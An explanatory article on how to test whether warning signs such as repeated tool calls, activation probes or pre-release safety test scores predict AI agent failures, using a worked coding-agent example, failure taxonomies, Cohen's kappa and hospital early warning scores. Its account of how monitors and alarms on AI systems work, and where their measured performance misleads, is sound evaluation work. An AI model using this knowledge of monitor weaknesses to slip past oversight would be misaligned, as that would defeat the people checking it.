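# How to test whether a warning sign predicts AI system failure

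## What a leading indicator is and what it means for one to predict failure

A leading indicator, or warning sign, of failure in an AI system is something people can observe before the system fails and that, on someone's claim, means a failure has become more likely. Proposed signs include a fall in a model's score on a safety test before release, and an agent that makes the same tool call over and over. (An agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, calling tools such as a search engine or a code editor and reading what comes back.)

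*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) advises teams to set automated alerts on unusual sequences of tool calls and on repeated failed steps. A team following this advice needs to know how likely a failure is when an alert goes off, and whether enough time remains to prevent it. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) gives the example of a delivery robot that never arrives with its parcel. Engineers may well be able to explain the failure afterwards, but the decision about where to send the robot depends on whether anyone could have anticipated it.

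### Leading and lagging indicators

Chemical plants used the terms "leading indicator" and "lagging indicator" before AI teams did. *Developing process safety indicators* (2006), a guide from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, bases leading indicators on routine checks that staff are carrying out critical activities as intended. Lagging indicators come from incidents and show that a desired safety outcome has already failed.

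Leading and lagging indicators can be hard to tell apart. Hopkins (2009), in *Thinking about process safety indicators*, found that the guide defines the terms inconsistently. A plant alarm that fails during a routine test is a leading indicator under the guide's formal wording but a lagging one in one of its own examples. Hopkins thought the label mattered less than whether the events happen often enough to give a meaningful rate. A site can go for years without an explosion, so its managers have to count something more frequent, such as leaks. It helps to treat an indicator as leading relative to a named failure. For example, an agent's repeated tool calls may come before the codebase breaks but well after whatever confused the agent.

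For AI agents, the obvious lagging indicator is the share of tasks that succeed. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) points out that a team monitoring only this number learns of a failure only after the run has failed. In the runs examined there, the first error tended to come early and accuracy never recovered, which left time for a warning before the run ended. But the steps in between looked normal individually, so a warning has to come from something other than checking each step on its own.

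### Where the proposed signs come from

Many leading indicators come from operating data, such as retries, cost per run, or input drift (a change in the kind of request users send). *Early Diagnosis of Wasted Computation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Failure-Aware Observability* (2026) computes a tool error rate, the share of tool results that report an error, and treats repeated actions as a rough sign that an agent is stuck in a loop.

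Leading indicators can also come from what a model writes. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) describes a simple statistical classifier that uses only information available after an agent's first tool call. Its features are how much the wording of the question, the search query and the returned text overlaps, how long the texts are, and whether the agent's words express uncertainty. On runs not used in training, these features helped distinguish the runs that later failed from those that succeeded.

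Other researchers look at the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while producing each piece of text. In *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers, called linear probes, on these numbers to raise an alarm before a response falls into endless repetition.

Test scores from before release are the most familiar warning sign, and people base their largest decisions on them. At OpenAI, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) compared such scores with what models did after release in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. One set of tests used prompts that had drawn bad behaviour from earlier models. When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one release to the next, these tests predicted the direction of the change correctly 54% of the time, barely better than chance.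 Replaying ordinary past conversations with the new model predicted it correctly 92% of the time. Both methods seem sensible, and only the comparison with later outcomes showed how much they differed in accuracy.

### A running example

A hypothetical team runs a coding agent 10,000 times a month, and 200 of those runs go seriously wrong. A colleague claims that a rising rate of repeated tool calls is a warning sign of these failures.

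The team first needs to define the failure event, the outcome the sign is supposed to predict, precisely enough that two people would record it the same way. It defines failure as a run that leaves the shared code failing at least one test that it passed before. The team also needs to define an alarm, the point at which the sign crosses a threshold fixed in advance. Here the alarm goes off when 5 of the agent's last 20 tool calls repeat an earlier call with identical arguments.

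At step 40 of one failing run, the agent deletes a function that other code depends on. Step 40 is the onset, the moment the failure begins, although nobody notices until the tests run at step 65. The alarm goes off at step 28, so the lead time, from first alarm to onset, is 12 steps. If the alarm had first gone off at step 50, the lead time would be minus 10 steps, even though the team would still have learned of the problem 15 steps before the tests ran.

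The team also sets a horizon of 30 steps, the period after an alarm within which the failure must begin for the alarm to count as correct. The team chooses the horizon but measures the lead time from the records, and people easily mistake one for the other. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) describe the horizon in *PrefixGuard*, a monitor for AI agents, as "not a guaranteed warning lead". In one of their failed runs, the first alert came at step 13 and the final verdict at step 20. Their training records mark only whether a run failed, so those seven steps run to the end of the task, and the failure may have begun earlier.

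With one run as the unit of alarm, meaning the thing against which the team counts each alarm, suppose a month's records look like this:

| | Failing runs | Healthy runs |
|---|---|---|
| First alarm 1 to 30 steps before the onset | 120 | n/a |
| First alarm after the onset | 40 | n/a |
| Alarm at any point | 160 | 490 |
| No alarm | 40 | 9,310 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 |

The base rate is the share of all runs that fail (200 of 10,000, or 2%). Sensitivity is the share of failures that an alarm preceded (120 of 200, or 60%). The false-alarm rate is the share of healthy runs that raised an alarm (490 of 9,800, or 5%). Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of alarms that a failure followed (120 of 650, or 18%). An alarm therefore raises the chance of a later failure about ninefold, but more than four in five alarms are not followed by a failure, mostly because healthy runs outnumber failing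 ones by 49 to 1.

Another measure, AUROC, needs no threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen failing run scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. If the team scores each run by its highest repeat rate and gets an AUROC of 0.9, the failing run in such a pair will have the higher score 90% of the time.

The alarms in the 490 healthy runs do not necessarily indicate a fault in the agent. *EmailBench* (2026), a benchmark of agents on office email tasks, notes that an agent may use a tool repeatedly to page through results or fetch several items, among other reasons. Counting only calls with identical arguments excludes many such cases, but it still counts a coding agent's sensible reruns of the same tests after every edit.

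### Sorting, detecting and warning

"This sign predicts failure" can mean any of three claims, which De Negri and colleagues measure separately in language models. The weakest is that the sign can tell failing runs from healthy ones once the runs are complete. The invented alarm does this fairly well, going off in 160 of the 200 failing runs and staying off in 9,310 of the 9,800 healthy ones. That would help a team decide which of last month's runs to inspect. An AUROC computed on whole runs supports only this claim, because a run's highest score may come long after the damage.

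To detect a failure under way, the alarm must also sound while the run is still going. The 40 late alarms in the table are detections. They can save money or limit harm, but they come too late to prevent the failure. Only the 120 early alarms support the claim that the sign warns of failure in advance. Saying that the alarm "caught 80% of failures" combines the two groups.

A similar real case shows how much the onset matters. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Going in Circles*, tested Jev, a fast model that picks actions from a list without writing out any reasoning, on text-based tasks with a limit of 100 steps. They counted a repetition whenever Jev took the same action for at least the third time in the same observed situation. On MapReader, a game of navigation and retrieval, Jev failed 61 of the 64 tasks with repetition and none of the 36 without it. On a set of household tasks,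 it failed 30 of the 44 with repetition and none of the 90 without it.

The sign is impressive at separating failed tasks from successful ones, though 61% of all MapReader tasks failed, a far higher base rate than the coding team's 2%. Whether it gives warning depends on what counts as the failure. If the failure is running out of steps at step 100, a loop that starts at step 30 gives 70 steps of warning. If the failure begins when the agent stops making progress, the loop is itself the failure, and the sign detects it rather than predicting it.

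Some failures also happen without a loop before them. In a cooking game, Yu and colleagues let a stronger model, GPT-6 Astra, take over for up to two actions whenever Jev began to loop. Jev still lost 17 of 100 games, each after an irreversible action that Jev itself took. An irreversible action such as destroying a needed ingredient takes only one step, so a sign that requires a third repetition cannot come before it.

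### Prediction, cause and usefulness

A sign can predict a failure without causing it. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) reports an example from coding agents. Every agent in the comparison took more steps when it failed than when it succeeded, by between 14% and 112%. But when agents were compared on the same task, the ones that succeeded took more steps. Run length predicts failure across tasks of varying difficulty because harder tasks take more steps and are more likely to end in failure. A team that capped the number of steps to prevent failures might cut off runs that were about to succeed.

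Repetition was partly a cause of Jev's failures on MapReader and partly a symptom. Yu and colleagues tried two ways of forbidding Jev to repeat itself. These cut excess repetitions from 5,462 to about 40 and raised success from 39 tasks in 100 to 62, so looping had caused some of the failures. The remaining 38 tasks failed with hardly any looping, which suggests that Jev did not know what to do next and had been repeating itself as a result.

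Whether a warning sign is useful is a separate question, because it depends on what people do when the sign appears. When a larger language model took over for up to two actions at each loop, success on MapReader rose to between 97 and 100 tasks out of 100, depending on the model. Some of that gain might have come from the extra help regardless of its timing, so the researchers also had the larger model take over at random moments, for roughly the same number of actions. Success was 74 tasks with help at random moments and 99 with help at the loops. The random takeovers lasted one action at a time and the others up to two, so the comparison is imperfect, but it is evidence that the sign was worth acting on even though it was only part of the cause. A sign can also predict failure very well and still be useless, as the coding team's alarm would be if it always came one step before the damage.

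### Hospital early warning scores

Hospitals have used warning signs for longer than AI teams have, and on a much larger scale. An early warning score is a formula that uses a patient's vital signs to estimate how likely the patient is to deteriorate, which usually means dying or going into intensive care. *Early warning scores for detecting deterioration in adult hospital patients* (Gerry, Bonnici and colleagues, 2020) estimates that these scores are used hundreds of millions of times a year.

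Britain's standard version is the National Early Warning Score, and the Royal College of Physicians' *National Early Warning Score (NEWS) 2* (2017) describes its current form. Staff measure breathing rate, oxygen saturation, blood pressure, pulse, temperature and level of consciousness, score each reading from 0 to 3 by how far it is from normal, and add 2 points if the patient needs extra oxygen.

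On the college's chart, *The NEWS scoring system* (2017), a patient who breathes 22 times a minute gets 2 points. An oxygen saturation of 95%, a pulse of 100 and a temperature of 38.5°C add 1 point each, and normal blood pressure and full alertness add none. No single reading looks dramatic, but the total of 5 is high enough to trigger an alarm. Under the college's *Clinical response to the NEWS trigger thresholds* (2017), a nurse must then tell the medical team immediately, request an urgent assessment and check the patient at least every hour. A patient who scores 0 may wait 12 hours between checks. A patient with the same readings while on extra oxygen would score 7, which calls for an emergency assessment by a team with critical care skills.

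Like the coding team's problem, this example has a measurement, a threshold, a response, and a bad outcome that most cases never reach. The onset is also ambiguous, since a patient who scores 5 may already be seriously ill. In that case the score detects the illness and warns of the death or intensive care that may follow. The college says the score aids clinical assessment but cannot replace judgement, so a worried doctor should act whatever the total.

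Hospitals are also a useful comparison because their mistakes are on record. Gerry and colleagues reviewed 95 studies that developed or tested hospital warning scores and rated every one at high risk of bias, so wide use is poor evidence that a sign works. The comparison is weaker on how long a result stays valid. The Royal College of Physicians rules out using its warning score for children or pregnant women, whose bodies may respond differently to acute illness, but adult physiology does not change from one year to the next. A team that replaces the model inside its coding agent may find that the new model fails in different ways and shows different signs beforehand.

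## What lists and taxonomies of failure signs establish

Most proposed warning signs for AI systems come from lists. Vendors, consultants and engineers write some of these lists from experience, and researchers write others as taxonomies, which sort failures into named categories. A behaviour can be listed because someone noticed it in a system that failed. That makes it worth investigating, but it does not show that it predicts failure.

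### Practitioners' lists

Virtual Employee's *Early Warning Signs That an AI System Is Breaking* (2026) is a typical vendor's guide. It lists signs such as slower responses, costs that grow faster than use, users who retry their requests, and an assistant that makes the same tool call twice. According to the guide, operational signs like these often appear weeks before formal measures of quality visibly decline.

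The guide gives no data on lead time to support its claim that the signs appear "weeks before" failure. Its main examples include the property company Zillow, which wrote off $407.9 million in 2021 on homes it had bought for more than it then expected to sell them for, and the delivery firm DPD, whose chatbot swore at a customer after a system update. The guide includes no record of response times, costs or retries in the weeks before either failure. It also gives no false-alarm rate, though it acknowledges that live systems are noisy and that slower responses do not always mean decline. It advises teams to treat the signs as reasons to investigate, which is more modest than the "weeks before" claim and much easier to defend.

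Torgunakova and Turner (2026) say in *7 signs your team is losing control of your AI-built app* that most symptoms show up early and are relatively easy to fix. They write for Evil Martians, a consultancy that repairs software built with AI coding tools. Their opening case is a colour-palette generator that became slow as it grew. An engineer found that every mouse movement over the palette redrew the whole grid, and fixed the problem. The repair is good evidence that the engineer's diagnosis was right, but the slowness was itself the failure, so the case shows a failure being detected, not predicted.

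Consultants' post-mortems start with projects that have already gone wrong. *Five Post-Mortems From the Field* (Data Science & Engineering Experts, May 2026) gives a symptom, a root cause and a remedy for each of five patterns of failure. In one, users complain three weeks after launch that answers have got worse, and the team cannot tell which change made them worse because it never built a set of test cases. The consultancy concludes that all five failures were preventable before development began. That may be true, but the patterns come from stalled and failed projects, and plenty of successful projects may also have launched without test cases.

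Both consultancies sell help with the problems they describe, so they have a reason to choose signs that many readers will recognise in their own systems. A sign that most systems show is likely to raise many false alarms.

### How many taxonomies there are

The MIT AI Risk Repository, a public database, provides a rough count of published classifications of AI risk. It began in August 2024 with 43 frameworks. Its *Repository Update* (2025) lists later additions of 13, 9 and 9, which bring the total to 74 by December 2025, with more than 1,700 coded risks. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *About Us* page gives lower figures (more than 65 frameworks and papers and more than 1,600 risks) and describes research in the area as fragmented across overlapping frameworks.

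Many of these 74 frameworks deal with harms to society, such as misuse or geopolitical risk, rather than technical failure. Some are based on real events. One of the December 2025 additions sorts 499 publicly reported incidents involving generative AI, and another draws on 135 incidents involving chatbots. Incident reports are useful for identifying what can go wrong, but they omit the times when the same systems behaved the same way and no incident followed.

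### How researchers build them

For AI agents, later researchers often start from MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) built it with six expert annotators from 150 traces, which are records of what a group of cooperating agents wrote and did during a task. It has 14 failure modes in three groups: flaws in the system's design, misalignment between agents, and inadequate checking of the result. One of them, step repetition, is close to the coding team's proposed sign.

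Other taxonomies are compiled from published research instead of labelled runs. *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (Vinay, 2025) collects fifteen failure modes and groups them by whether they arise in the model's reasoning, in its input, or in the surrounding software. Repetition is part of one mode, in which an agent loops and never finishes, and repeated attempts are also an indirect symptom of a breakdown in communication between agents. Vinay supports the modes with citations but did not label a set of runs, so the paper has no measure of agreement between raters and no test of whether any mode predicts failure.

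Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026), in *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, used both methods. They drew a first list of failure types from 397 failure records in the research literature, then extended it with 1,196 failures that developers had reported on GitHub, a site for sharing code and tracking bugs. The final list has 65 types. Failures in the literature more often involved planning, reasoning and knowledge, while those on GitHub were concentrated in tools, execution and infrastructure. They warn that this difference may reflect what people can observe and report rather than how often each failure happens. By their mapping, 63% of the GitHub failures belonged to types with no counterpart in MAST.

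Li and colleagues distinguish two kinds of failure that can produce repeated tool calls. If an agent keeps retrying a failed call and ignores the error message, they label this a failure of the agent to regulate itself. If the agent's request is valid but the outside service has changed or gone down, they label it a failure of the external tool. The two might look much the same in a log, and the coding team's alarm would combine them, although they need different repairs and may lead to serious failure at different rates.

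Researchers can also check whether a taxonomy is complete. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) does this with 3,211 failed runs and 26 detailed labels. Random samples of 50 runs contained every broad category and about 81% of the detailed labels, but it took 2,000 runs to find 99% of the labels. This is good evidence that the taxonomy leaves out little that went wrong in those runs. It doesn't show whether any label predicts failure, because every run in the collection had failed.

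### A category that depended on the order of the tests

Even the claim that a kind of failure is common can be fragile. In *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, Beesetty (2026) set out to measure "compositional collapse", a failure in which a model identifies a detail needed to solve a problem and then drops or misuses it. For example, the model might write that a rate changes partway through and then calculate as if it stayed the same.

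Twelve models answered mathematical word problems in eleven languages, which gave 2,316 usable records. In a separate call, Claude Sonnet 5, which was also one of the twelve models, acted as the "inspector". It compared each answer with the correct one and quoted any evidence it found for each category of failure. Of the 2,316 answers, 1,546 were wrong, and collapse appeared to be the most common failure in every model.

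However, 775 of the wrong answers (50.1%) had evidence for more than one category. Nearly all of these had evidence of both collapse and "reasoning drift", in which the early steps are correct and a later step introduces an error that spreads. Beesetty's classifier tested the categories in a fixed order and gave each wrong answer the label of the first match. An answer that mentioned the changing rate but left it out three lines later could therefore be labeled collapse or drift, depending on which test came first.

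Beesetty then tried all six orders. Collapse accounted for between 26.4% and 76.4% of failures, and it was the most common category in only three of the six. Swapping just collapse and drift changed the most common category in eleven of the twelve models. A team that decided to watch for collapse because of the original result would have been relying on an arbitrary choice in the code.

### Measuring agreement with kappa

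Beesetty also checked whether people would apply the label as the inspector did. Native speakers of all eleven languages read 179 of the answers. They first judged whether each answer was correct, and agreed with the inspector 97.8% of the time. For the 142 answers they judged wrong, they also said whether the model had noticed a key detail and then dropped or misused it. Their answers compare with the inspector's labels as follows:

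| | Person: collapse | Person: not collapse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector: collapse | 38 | 56 | 94 |
| Inspector: not collapse | 14 | 34 | 48 |
| Total | 52 | 90 | 142 |

The inspector and the person agree on 38 + 34 = 72 of the 142 answers, or 50.7%. Some of that agreement would occur even if their labels were unrelated. The inspector chose "collapse" for 94 answers and the person for 52, so by chance both would choose it (94/142) × (52/142) = 24.24% of the time and both would reject it (48/142) × (90/142) = 21.42% of the time. The total agreement expected by chance is 45.7%.

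Cohen's kappa measures how far two raters get beyond this, as a share of the distance from chance to complete agreement:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for complete agreement, was (0.5070 − 0.4567) / (1 − 0.4567) = 0.093 for the kind of mistake and 0.932 for whether the answers were correct. The people and the inspector could evidently both recognise a mistake, but they agreed on what kind it was only slightly more than expected by chance.

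A low kappa could mean that the category is too vague for anyone to apply consistently, or that the inspector applies it in an unusual way. To distinguish between these explanations, Beesetty had a second native speaker of each language label the same 142 answers. On the 121 answers that both people labeled definitively, their kappa with each other was 0.659, while neither group's kappa with the inspector exceeded 0.094. The second group had marked the other 21 answers "unclear", and counting all of those as collapse lowers the kappa between people to 0.467, which is still far above their agreement with the inspector.

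The inspector's instructions were mostly at fault. Beesetty gave the same model the instructions written for the human reviewers, word for word. Its agreement with the second group rose from 0.147 to 0.636 on the 106 answers that it and both people could label definitely. The original prompt counted details that a model invented, called for evidence of every category in every answer, offered no example, and had the inspector judge against the reference answer. The new instructions changed all of this at once, so the experiment cannot show which difference mattered most. The two groups of people also saw the same example of collapse, which may have led them to interpret collapse in the same narrow way.

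Translation errors in the test accounted for another part of the disagreement. The inspector found collapse 1.81 times as often as the first group of people did. Much of the excess came from two problems about dogs. In the English text, some of the puppies have spots, but the Bengali and Chinese translations left this out. The reference answer was still 89%, although the translated text supports an answer of 11%. Across the 32 answers to these problems in the two languages, the inspector recorded 27 cases of collapse, while the two groups of people recorded 4 and 8. Outside the round that contained these problems, the inspector found collapse only 1.17 times as often as people did.

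Beesetty recommends four checks before anyone compares rates of failure between models:

- Reverse the order in which the categories are tested. If the most common category changes, report the share of failures with any evidence for each category instead.
- Report how often the categories overlap.
- Have people label a sample independently, and include the hard cases. Beesetty's own early sample of six languages showed almost no difference between the inspector's rate and the human rate, because the first languages to come back were the ones in which the models did best.
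- If people and the automated judge differ in a consistent direction, find the items responsible before reporting the difference as a rate.

The study covers one category, one inspector prompt and eight underlying maths problems. Beesetty treats the wider lesson as a hypothesis about other taxonomies. Still, the first two checks need little more than a second pass over existing labels, so a team has little reason to skip them.

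### How well raters agree on other taxonomies

MAST has a much higher kappa, 0.88, which its annotators reached after three rounds of five traces each, revising the definitions between rounds. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), which classifies the failures of agents that carry out research projects, reports 0.85 in the last of five such rounds. Revising definitions this way is a sensible way to make them clearer, but the final kappa measures agreement among people who helped to settle what the categories mean. An engineer who has only the written definitions may agree with them less.

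Li and colleagues show how much calibration can change agreement between labellers. In a pilot, kappa was only about 0.3 to 0.4. In the later check, two people independently labelled the type of failure, and kappa was 0.65 for 150 GitHub failures and 0.72 for 80 records from the literature. This is respectable agreement given that they had 65 types to choose from.

Some judgements remain hard even for experts. In *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), four expert annotators judged whether agents had properly grounded what they told each other, rather than, for example, stating a count that nobody had confirmed. Their agreement was 0.398 on Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among more than two raters. *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for multi-agent systems, found that language models acting as judges also disagreed about detailed causes of failure, even when given identical inputs and definitions.

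A high percentage of agreement can also be misleading. *Beyond Fault Localization* (2026) reports that two reviewers agreed on 97.2% of 180 failure labels, yet kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.53. The reviewers were accepting or rejecting proposed labels, and they accepted nearly all of them. At those acceptance rates, they would agree about 94% of the time by chance, so the observed agreement was only about three percentage points higher than chance.

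*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) takes another approach to identifying which agent and which step caused a failure. Its three annotators discussed the uncertain cases until they all accepted the same answer. This can produce a careful answer key, but it does not show how often the annotators would have agreed if they had worked alone.

### From an agreed label to a predictor

Even if the coding team's engineers can agree on which runs are "stuck in a loop", their agreement is not enough to make the label a warning sign.

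A label can serve as a warning sign only if someone can apply it before the failure begins. MAST's annotators worked from traces of finished runs. An engineer who reads a whole run knows how it ended, and may see a loop at step 28 that would have looked like a reasonable retry at the time. The team's alarm rule avoids this problem because a computer can apply it at every step using only what has happened so far. But the rule is separate from the engineers' label, so the team has to either check that it picks out the runs its engineers would call loops or test the rule instead of the label.

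The sign must also be more common before failures than in comparable successful runs. A list drawn only from failures cannot show this because it includes no successful runs. Beesetty's reviewers, for instance, considered collapse only after judging an answer wrong, so their labels cannot show how often a model drops a detail and still answers correctly.

Cemri and colleagues did compare successful and failed runs for MAST, using ChatDev and MetaGPT, two systems in which agents take on the roles of people in a software company. In ChatDev, step repetition occurred in 20% of both successful and failed runs, so it would not have helped predict the outcome. In MetaGPT, it occurred in 16.7% of successful runs and 22.2% of failed ones. The samples appear to have been about 30 runs per system, so a single run could account for the MetaGPT difference.

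When Yu and colleagues tested Jev on MapReader, repetition separated failed runs from successful ones far better than it did in MAST. But they counted repetitions by a strict rule, while MAST's annotators used their judgement. The systems also differ, since an agent that writes software may have good reasons to repeat a step, whereas a player that takes the same action in the same place for the third time is probably lost. So the coding team cannot assume that either result applies to its own system. It has to count repetition in its own successful and failed runs, then check how early the repetition appears and whether the pattern holds in runs it did not use to choose the sign.

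### What a taxonomy can do without predicting anything

Most taxonomies of failure were made for purposes other than prediction, so it would be unfair to judge them only as predictors. Naming failures lets researchers see changes that a success rate does not show. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) studies agents that can consult a stronger model, and uses MAST's labels to describe the runs that still failed. On SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, failures of checking were common under every arrangement. When the consultations were allocated from outside the agent, one agent also often ignored another's input. The paper treats these labels as a description of the remaining failures, not as proof that a particular consultation caused one. Even so, a developer can learn from them that an agent may ignore advice, and can look for ways to make the agent use it.

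Labels can also help engineers choose repairs. Under Li and colleagues' scheme, an agent that ignores error messages needs retry limits and better recovery, while a change in an outside service requires checks on the format of requests and on the service itself. Engineers can use that distinction after a failure, whether or not repeated calls would have predicted it.

A taxonomy can also supply hypotheses. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) compared three case studies with MAST. Two clearly matched its categories, including one in which pressure to agree suppressed a correct minority view, and the third matched only approximately. The paper suggests that a system's specification alone may be enough to predict which of MAST's failures the system will show. Researchers could test this by writing down the failures they expect from a new design,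 running it, and having people who have not seen the prediction label the results.

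## Writing the claim so that it can be proved wrong

The coding team's colleague first claimed that a rising rate of repeated tool calls means a run is heading for serious failure. This is so vague that almost no result could contradict it. The colleague can say that the agent recovered just in time if a run ends well after an alarm, or that it was a different kind of failure if a run fails without one. To test the claim, the team has to decide in advance which results would count against it.

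Even "repeated tool calls" can be defined in several ways, which could give different results on the same runs. *Wink* (2026) looks for coding agents that make the same or a similar call three or more times in a row. *ProcCtrlBench* (2026) separates near-identical calls that change nothing from cycles in which an agent alternates between two calls. Such an agent may never make the same call twice in a row, so a rule that counts only consecutive repeats could miss the cycle. Yu and colleagues' rule requires the same observed situation as well as the same action, so it would probably not count a test that the agent reruns after an edit. The coding team's rule (5 of the last 20 calls repeat an earlier call with identical arguments) catches the cycle but also counts the rerun.

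### The eight fields of a testable claim

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) lists eight things that a claim about a monitor must specify: target, observability, identity, timing, unit, comparator, calibration and cost. Gao calls this list an Operational Validity Contract. Gao wrote it for monitors that read a model's activations, but it needs little change to suit the coding team's alarm.

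The target is what the alarm should predict, which for the coding team is a run that breaks a working test. If the team didn't specify the target, someone could check the alarm against runs that engineers call "stuck", and it would do well only because "stuck" mostly means repeating calls. The timing is when the team reads the score relative to the failure. A score read at the end of a run may include repeated calls the agent made after the failure, while trying to repair the damage.

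Observability covers the information available at the moment of the alarm, and the comparator is the simpler source of information that the sign must beat. At step 28, the team knows the task, the number of steps so far and any error messages, so the comparator should include all of these. Almost any sign looks valuable against a comparator that leaves some of them out. Run length alone would be a weak comparator because it partly reflects how hard a task is. A better candidate, from *Beyond Resolution Rates*, is whether the agent reads the code before editing it, which is visible within the first ten steps and correlated with the outcome for every agent.

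Identity names whatever must not appear in both the records used to build the alarm and the records used to test it. If an agent attempts one task several times and those attempts are split between the two sets, the alarm may do well because it has learned the quirks of that task. Gao found that 207 of the 969 distinct requests in one published test set also appeared in its training set. Calibration covers the rule the team uses to choose a threshold and the separate records it uses to do so. If the team picks "5 of the last 20" because it works best on certain runs, then reports the results on those runs, the alarm will look better than it is.

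The team must also specify whether it will count results per step or per run. A false alarm in 5% of steps would be far more disruptive than one in 5% of runs, because each run has dozens of steps. The choice can also change how good a predictor looks. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.86 per hospital stay and 0.62 per prediction for the same model and patients. Alarms can also delay work, use computing and reviewers' time, and lead someone to stop a run that would have succeeded. If an engineer spends ten minutes on each of the coding team's 650 monthly alarms, that comes to about 108 hours a month. The team needs an estimate like this to judge whether a 5% false-alarm rate is acceptable.

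### Three levels of claim

Gao also separates three levels of claim, each of which needs more evidence than the one before.

The weakest claim is that the signal contains information about failure. To show this, researchers finalize the monitor, then check that it ranks failing cases above healthy ones in data that wasn't used to build it. The coding team could make this claim with an AUROC of 0.9 on new runs.

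A stronger claim is that the signal improves prediction. To support it, the monitor has to beat a capable comparator that has the same information at the same moment, by a margin too large to attribute to chance. Gao calls this "restricted" predictive value because the gain is relative to one particular comparator. A model computes its activations from the text it has read, so an ideal analyst of that text could predict just as well without them. The coding team's repeat rate likewise comes entirely from the log, so beating the comparator would show that the rate is a convenient summary of the log, not that it contains information the log lacks.

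The strongest claim is that the signal supports an alarm policy, a fixed rule for when to raise an alarm. This requires a threshold chosen on separate data, acceptable detection and false alarm rates at that threshold, enough failures in the test, evidence that the threshold still works on new data, and stated costs. Gao treats whether acting on the alarm does any good as a separate question.

None of Gao's four case studies reached the top level. Two showed an improvement in prediction, and two showed only that the information was present. In one of these last two, a monitor with an AUROC of 0.92 caught none of 38 cases of unsafe behaviour at its stricter threshold. These results show that the contract can reject weak claims, but not whether its demands are set at the right level, since no claim has yet met them all. Gao chose one demand, that an alarm catch at least 80% of failures, for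 this project and does not present it as a general standard.

### How the definition of failure changes the result

Sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages organs, has several official definitions. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tested one model against three of them on 198,494 hospital visits, without showing staff the model's scores. Researchers mostly use Sepsis-3, American hospitals report their quality of care under SEP-1, and public health agencies track cases with the Adult Sepsis Event. The PPVs and lead times below are for thresholds that balance sensitivity against false alarms.

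| Definition | Visits with sepsis | AUROC | PPV | Median lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | 2.9% | 0.89 | 11.4% | 3.4 hours |
| SEP-1 | 1.2% | 0.94 | 6.8% | 4.5 hours |
| Adult Sepsis Event | 2.0% | 0.85 | 5.9% | 1.4 hours |

Every row uses the same model and patients. Someone advertising the model could quote the AUROC and lead time from SEP-1 and the PPV from Sepsis-3. SEP-1 has the best AUROC but a much lower PPV than Sepsis-3, at least partly because it counts fewer than half as many cases.

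Even a single definition can leave room for choice. Sepsis-3 does not say when sepsis begins, so researchers use the time of organ damage, the time when doctors first suspected infection, or the earlier of the two. In *Subtle variation in sepsis-III definitions markedly influences predictive performance*, Cohen, Foster and colleagues (2024) tested three models under each onset time. The best model scored an AUROC of 0.829 using the earlier of the two times, while the worst scored 0.844 using the time of suspected infection, so someone comparing those two scores from separate papers would have chosen the worst model.

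Much of this gap came from differences in which patients were excluded. Cohen and colleagues left out anyone who developed sepsis within four hours of entering intensive care, which removed more people under the "earlier of the two" reading. When they applied the strictest exclusions throughout, the worst model's score fell from 0.844 to 0.795 and the reversal disappeared. The coding team could make a similar mistake by dropping runs that fail in their first 20 steps because the alarm has too few calls to work with. The alarm would probably miss those failures in practice, so they belong in the test.

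### Marking the onset

A coding agent's failure also has more than one possible starting point. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 1,184 failed runs and marked the error that decided the outcome (median step about 7), the point after which the agent never recovered (about 12), and the first visible sign of trouble (about 16).

Suppose an alarm goes off at step 10 of a run that follows these medians. It is 3 steps late if the onset is defined as the decisive error, 2 steps early if it is the point of no recovery, and 6 steps early if it is the first visible sign. Choosing a later onset makes every alarm look earlier and turns some late detections into warnings.

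The trouble may start before the decisive error. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to find the earliest error that led to each failure. In 37 of 88 runs, this error came before the step that human annotators had marked as decisive. Wang and colleagues consider the two findings compatible, because the annotators marked the step that, if corrected, would have prevented the failure. A team can use either step as the onset, provided it chooses before seeing any lead times.

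Annotators need written rules for finding the onset. *TrajAudit* (2026) has them mark an error only once the agent has settled on a flawed direction, not while it is still exploring several hypotheses. Two people label every run independently, and a third settles disagreements. Some runs will remain unclear. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) kept only the 86 of its longer, code-heavy runs on which at least two of three annotators agreed about the critical step. Excluding unclear runs makes the benchmark cleaner, but lead times measured only on the rest may not hold for failures that begin more gradually.

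If a language model marks the onsets, people need to check them. De Negri and colleagues had a model quote the words where each repetitive loop began, and reviewers then read the responses. For one of the three models studied, 10 of 139 marked onsets were 380 to 1,250 tokens too late, so alarms raised inside those loops had counted as early warnings. With corrected labels, the probes for that model flagged a smaller share of the text just before the onset, down by up to 12 percentage points on unfamiliar kinds of prompt.

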